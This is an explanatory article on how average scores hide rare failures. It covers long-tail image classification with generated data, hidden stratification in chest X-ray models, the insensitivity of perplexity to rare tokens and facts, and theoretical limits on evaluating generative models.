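Shao and colleagues got more benefit from a similar generator by filtering its images and giving them less weight in training. They generated enough images to bring every class up to 500, then used a classifier trained on the real images to discard those whose labels had a very low predicted probability. This removed about a quarter of the 39,153 generated images. When training the final classifier, they gave each remaining image 30 percent of the weight of a real one.

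| Classes in CIFAR100-LT | Accuracy, real images only | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 training images | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| Fewer than 20 | 9.1% | 29.0% |
| All | 38.3% | 50.7% |

The filter and the lower weight together added about 5 points to overall accuracy, which was 45.6 percent without them. Accuracy on the common classes rose slightly on this dataset, but on ImageNet-LT it fell from 64.0 to 63.2 percent, while accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 5.8 to 39.2 percent.

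Part of the improvement comes from balanced training, which helps a classifier even without a generator. Methods that reweighted or resampled the real images without generating any reached up to 46.6 percent on CIFAR100-LT. Another method, which transfers features from common classes to rare ones inside the classifier, reached 48.9 percent, only 1.8 points below *DiffuLT*.

An outside generator can add information that the long-tailed dataset lacks. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3 to add images to an unbalanced collection from which a network was learning general visual features. A simple classifier using those features scored 49.1 percent on CIFAR-100, up from 38.6. But a balanced collection of the original size gave only 37.0 percent, so balance alone can't explain the gain. The extra images and what Stable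 Diffusion had learned from its much larger training set probably matter more.

Generated images can also lower a classifier's accuracy when real ones are plentiful. In *Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026), a classifier trained on balanced, real CIFAR-10 images reached 93.43 percent accuracy. Classifiers that also trained on images from one of three generators fitted to CIFAR10-LT reached between 91.42 and 91.72 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but accuracy fell with all three generators.

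## Do averages hide rare failures in language models and classifiers too?

Averages also hide rare failures in classifiers and language models. Errors can't cancel out in an accuracy score the way they can when FID pools images, but rare failures still barely change the score. If a class makes up 1 percent of the test set, a classifier that gets every example of it wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

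### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A classifier can also score well on a class but fail on an unlabelled subgroup within it, like the fire engines among the trucks in the earlier example. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

Their most serious case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it showed a drain.

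Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for the cases with a drain (about 80 percent of them) and 0.77 for those without one. The classifier therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already treated than on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

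The three figures don't quite fit together, because if they all used the same images of patients without the condition, the overall AUC would be 0.8 · 0.94 + 0.2 · 0.77 = 0.91. But the gap between the two subgroups is large, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap with a classifier trained on another collection, CheXpert (AUC 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without).

Rarity is only one cause of hidden stratification. In a test of hip-fracture detection with 643 fractures, the classifier found 98.1 percent overall but only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures. Cervical fractures made up 13 percent of all the fractures but about seven of the twelve that the classifier missed. It did better on the rarest type, which had 29 cases, finding 95.7 percent. In a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, a classifier did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common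 subgroup. The training labels for that subgroup were poor, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the failure had little clinical importance.

One performance gap between subgroups can also explain another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) studied a known gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect pneumothorax. When the researchers balanced the test data for the presence of chest drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

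Grouping images by their features, described earlier as a way to find unlabelled cases, has had mixed results with X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax classifier's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the high-error cluster and 84 percent of the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the subgroups in the bone and joint X-rays. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, instead clustered chest X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. AUC varied up to nearly twice as much between these clusters as between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions, so the errors were not spread evenly. But someone still has to work out what the badly classified images have in common.

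### Why loss per token says little about rare words

The standard overall score for a language model is its average loss per token. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Common tokens dominate this average. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most frequent 1 percent of tokens make up about 80 percent of text.

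A fact may depend on a single token. Suppose a biography of 1,000 tokens names the person's birthplace once. Model A gives the right town a probability of 0.5, model B gives it 0.001, and their losses on the other tokens are equal. B's loss on the birthplace token is higher by ln 500 ≈ 6.2, which raises its average loss by only 0.006. If A's perplexity is 20, B's is 20.1. B could make up the difference by reducing its loss on the other tokens by 0.2 percent, while still giving the right town a probability of 0.001.

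*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) shows average loss and loss on rare words moving in opposite directions. Kim trained small language models on the same text with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, and measured loss per word to make the models comparable.

| | Smallest vocabulary | Largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all words | 3.179 | 3.136 |
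| Average loss, rarest 20,000 words | 11.183 | 13.399 |

Perplexity improved from 24.0 to 23.0, but the typical probability of a rare word fell from about 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 660,000. The 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly three quarters of the total loss, so a small improvement on them outweighed a large decline on rare words.

A high loss on rare words isn't a failure in itself, because rare words are harder to predict even for a perfect model. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), every base model tested gave grammatical sentences a lower probability as their words became rarer, as a model that had learned the true frequencies would. Kim's experiment gives evidence of harm because one model did worse than another on the same rare words.

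Loss also mixes accuracy with confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence. If its accuracy is a and its confidence is s, then

average loss = −a · ln s − (1 − a) · ln(1 − s)

A model that is always 99.9 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time has a loss of 0.69, while one that is always 80 percent confident and right 80 percent of the time has a loss of 0.50. The less accurate model therefore has the lower, or better, perplexity.

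### Facts with few supporting documents

A more direct test is to ask models about facts and split the results by how common each fact is. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for models with public training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000.

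People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many documents before the deletion, which is good evidence that the documents matter.

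Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia surveyed the research since then in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They conclude that common benchmarks still hide the problem, because many questions come from exams and Wikipedia trivia, and leaderboards rarely split scores by frequency. They also list ways a model can lose a rare fact after training. For example, many sampling methods discard low-probability tokens, which may include the correct rare name.

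Experiments suggest that the strongest models have stored many rare facts but can't always retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages.

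| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with reasoning, of those stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Letting the model reason before answering reduced the gap in recall from 21 points to 12.5. But even the least viewed Wikipedia pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article, so the facts on them aren't especially rare.

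*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026) tested much rarer facts, 791,060 of them, in Arabic and English. Each of five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, failed to show knowledge of between 67 and 93 percent of the facts in each language. Reasoning helped little. The models reasoned up to twice as long about facts they didn't know and still almost always got them wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict Calderon and colleagues, since reasoning can help a model find a stored fact but can't supply one it never learned, and these models were also weaker than Gemini 3 Pro.

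In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85 out of 1 on average. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

That contrast is less clear than it looks, because listing ten works is harder when there are only 32 to choose from. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02), which Smith and colleagues attribute to its high scores on nearly everything. The general trend is more convincing, since the correlation was positive for 37 of the 38 models, with a median of 0.55.

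A language model can fail on rare entities mostly by leaving facts out, rather than by stating more falsehoods. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the known facts about an entity a model could produce, and what share of its statements were correct. GPT-5.4 produced 24 percent of the known facts about the least popular entities and 39 percent of those about the most popular, while the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76 to 79 percent. A score based only on the share of correct statements would show little of that difference.

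### Which distances can a finite test measure?

Perplexity is one of many ways to compare a model with real data, and another overall score might be more sensitive to rare failures. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, proved limits on what any such score can achieve. In their framework, an evaluator has two models and a set of independent samples from the true distribution, and must choose the model with the smaller distance f from the truth. The distance is evaluable within a factor c if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

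f(chosen model) ≤ c · f(other model) + ε

This must hold for every pair of models and every true distribution, with a sample size that depends only on c, ε and δ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence fails this test for every c. For a true distribution q* and a model q, it is

KL = Σ q*(x) · ln(q*(x) / q(x))

This is how much more loss the model has, on average, than a perfect one. The proof uses two models that differ only in two rare outcomes.

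| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Rare outcome A | 0.000001 | 0.000001 · e^(−M) |
| Rare outcome B | 0.000001 · e^(−M) | 0.000001 |

Suppose the truth is identical to model 1. Model 1 then has a KL divergence of zero, and model 2's is about 0.000001 · M, which is 10 if M is 10 million. A test with 100,000 samples has a 90 percent chance of containing neither rare outcome. In that case both models get the same score, and the evaluator can only guess. If the guess is wrong, allowing a factor c doesn't help, because c times zero is zero. A larger test doesn't solve the problem either, because the same argument works with rarer outcomes and a larger M.

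The theorem depends on extreme probabilities. With M = 20, the divergence would be only 0.00002, so a wrong choice would hardly matter by this measure. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities never exceeds B, an evaluator can reliably compare their KL divergences with a number of samples proportional to B²/ε². But B can be very large for long documents, because differences in log probability add up over thousands of tokens.

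Distances based on bounded tests are evaluable. A test gives each sample a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a piece of code runs and 0 if it doesn't. The distance is the largest difference, over a chosen set of tests, between the average score on real data and on the model's output:

distance = largest |average score on real data − average score on model output|

If a set of yes-or-no tests has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many samples the tests can divide in every possible way, an evaluator can estimate the distance as precisely as desired with enough samples. If there is no such limit, the evaluator can still choose a model whose distance is at most about three times the other's, but no method can guarantee a smaller factor. Total variation distance has no such limit because it allows every possible test.

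These distances are reliable partly because rare events hardly affect them. In the example above, no test could distinguish the two models by more than about one in a million. Similarly, complete failure on a class that makes up 0.1 percent of the data might change the distance by only 0.001. An evaluator has to test that class separately to detect the failure.

A rare outcome that isn't in the test set can't affect perplexity, while one that is there can dominate it if the model gave it a tiny probability. Selecting the model with the best perplexity can therefore miss the one closest to the true distribution in total variation distance. Aiyer and colleagues proved that this selection is correct, to within ε, if at least one model's probabilities are all within a small percentage of the true ones. That percentage has to shrink in proportion to ε². An evaluator can't check this condition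 directly for natural text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Perplexity is still useful for comparing models on ordinary text, but a good value is weak evidence that a model handles rare cases.

### The case for averages

Averages use all the data, so they are far more precise than the scores of small classes. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, its accuracy on 10,000 test cases has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Estimating an average can also take few test questions. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used earlier models' results to choose informative questions, and estimated a new model's average to within 1 percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods. It needed a separate search to find individual failures.

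An average can also be the correct basis for a decision. Let u_c be the share of use that falls in class c, k_c the cost of an error there, and e_c the model's error rate. Then

expected cost per use = Σ u_c · k_c · e_c

If all errors are equally harmful and the test has the same mix of classes as actual use, the model with the lowest average error also does the least expected harm. Giving rare classes extra weight would then lead to more errors overall.

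### When the better average is the worse choice

Those conditions often don't hold. Suppose two classifiers give equally many false alarms, and a hospital tests them on 1,000 cases of pneumothorax, of which 800 have a chest drain and 200 don't. These results are invented:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Found, with drain | 95% | 85% |
| Found, without drain | 60% | 85% |
| Found, all cases | 88% | 85% |

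A has the better average. It misses 40 treated and 80 untreated cases, while B misses 120 treated and 30 untreated ones. If missing an untreated case is 20 times as bad as missing a treated one, A's weighted total is 40 + 80 · 20 = 1,640 and B's is 120 + 30 · 20 = 720. B is the better choice as long as missing an untreated case is more than 1.6 times as bad.

A change in use can have the same effect even if all errors are equally serious. B finds more cases than A when untreated patients make up more than 29 percent of all patients, as they might in an emergency department. For an individual patient without a drain, the relevant comparison is A's 60 percent against B's 85 percent, whatever the hospital's mix of patients. Someone who uses a language model only in Amharic, or only to ask about a rare disease, is in a similar position.

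Some regulators already expect more than an average score. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes testing on relevant subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### When the worst class picks the wrong model

Choosing the model with the best score on its worst class avoids this mistake but is sensitive to chance. Suppose model C's true accuracy is 92 percent on common classes and 80 percent on a rare one, while model D's is 90 and 70 percent. If the test has 9,990 common cases and 10 rare ones, D could score higher on the rare class by chance and be chosen over C.

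C almost always has the higher average, because the 2-point difference is about five times its standard error. The worst-class score depends almost entirely on the ten rare cases. If the two models' errors are independent, D gets more of those ten right in about one test in five, and they tie almost as often. An evaluator who uses the worst-class score and breaks ties at random would choose the worse model about 30 percent of the time. With 200 rare cases, that would fall to about 1 percent.

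Expected cost is usually a better basis for choosing a model than either the plain average or the worst class, but it requires an error rate for each class, with a margin of error for the small ones. If a developer publishes those rates rather than only a single average, a hospital can calculate the expected cost using its own error costs and mix of patients.
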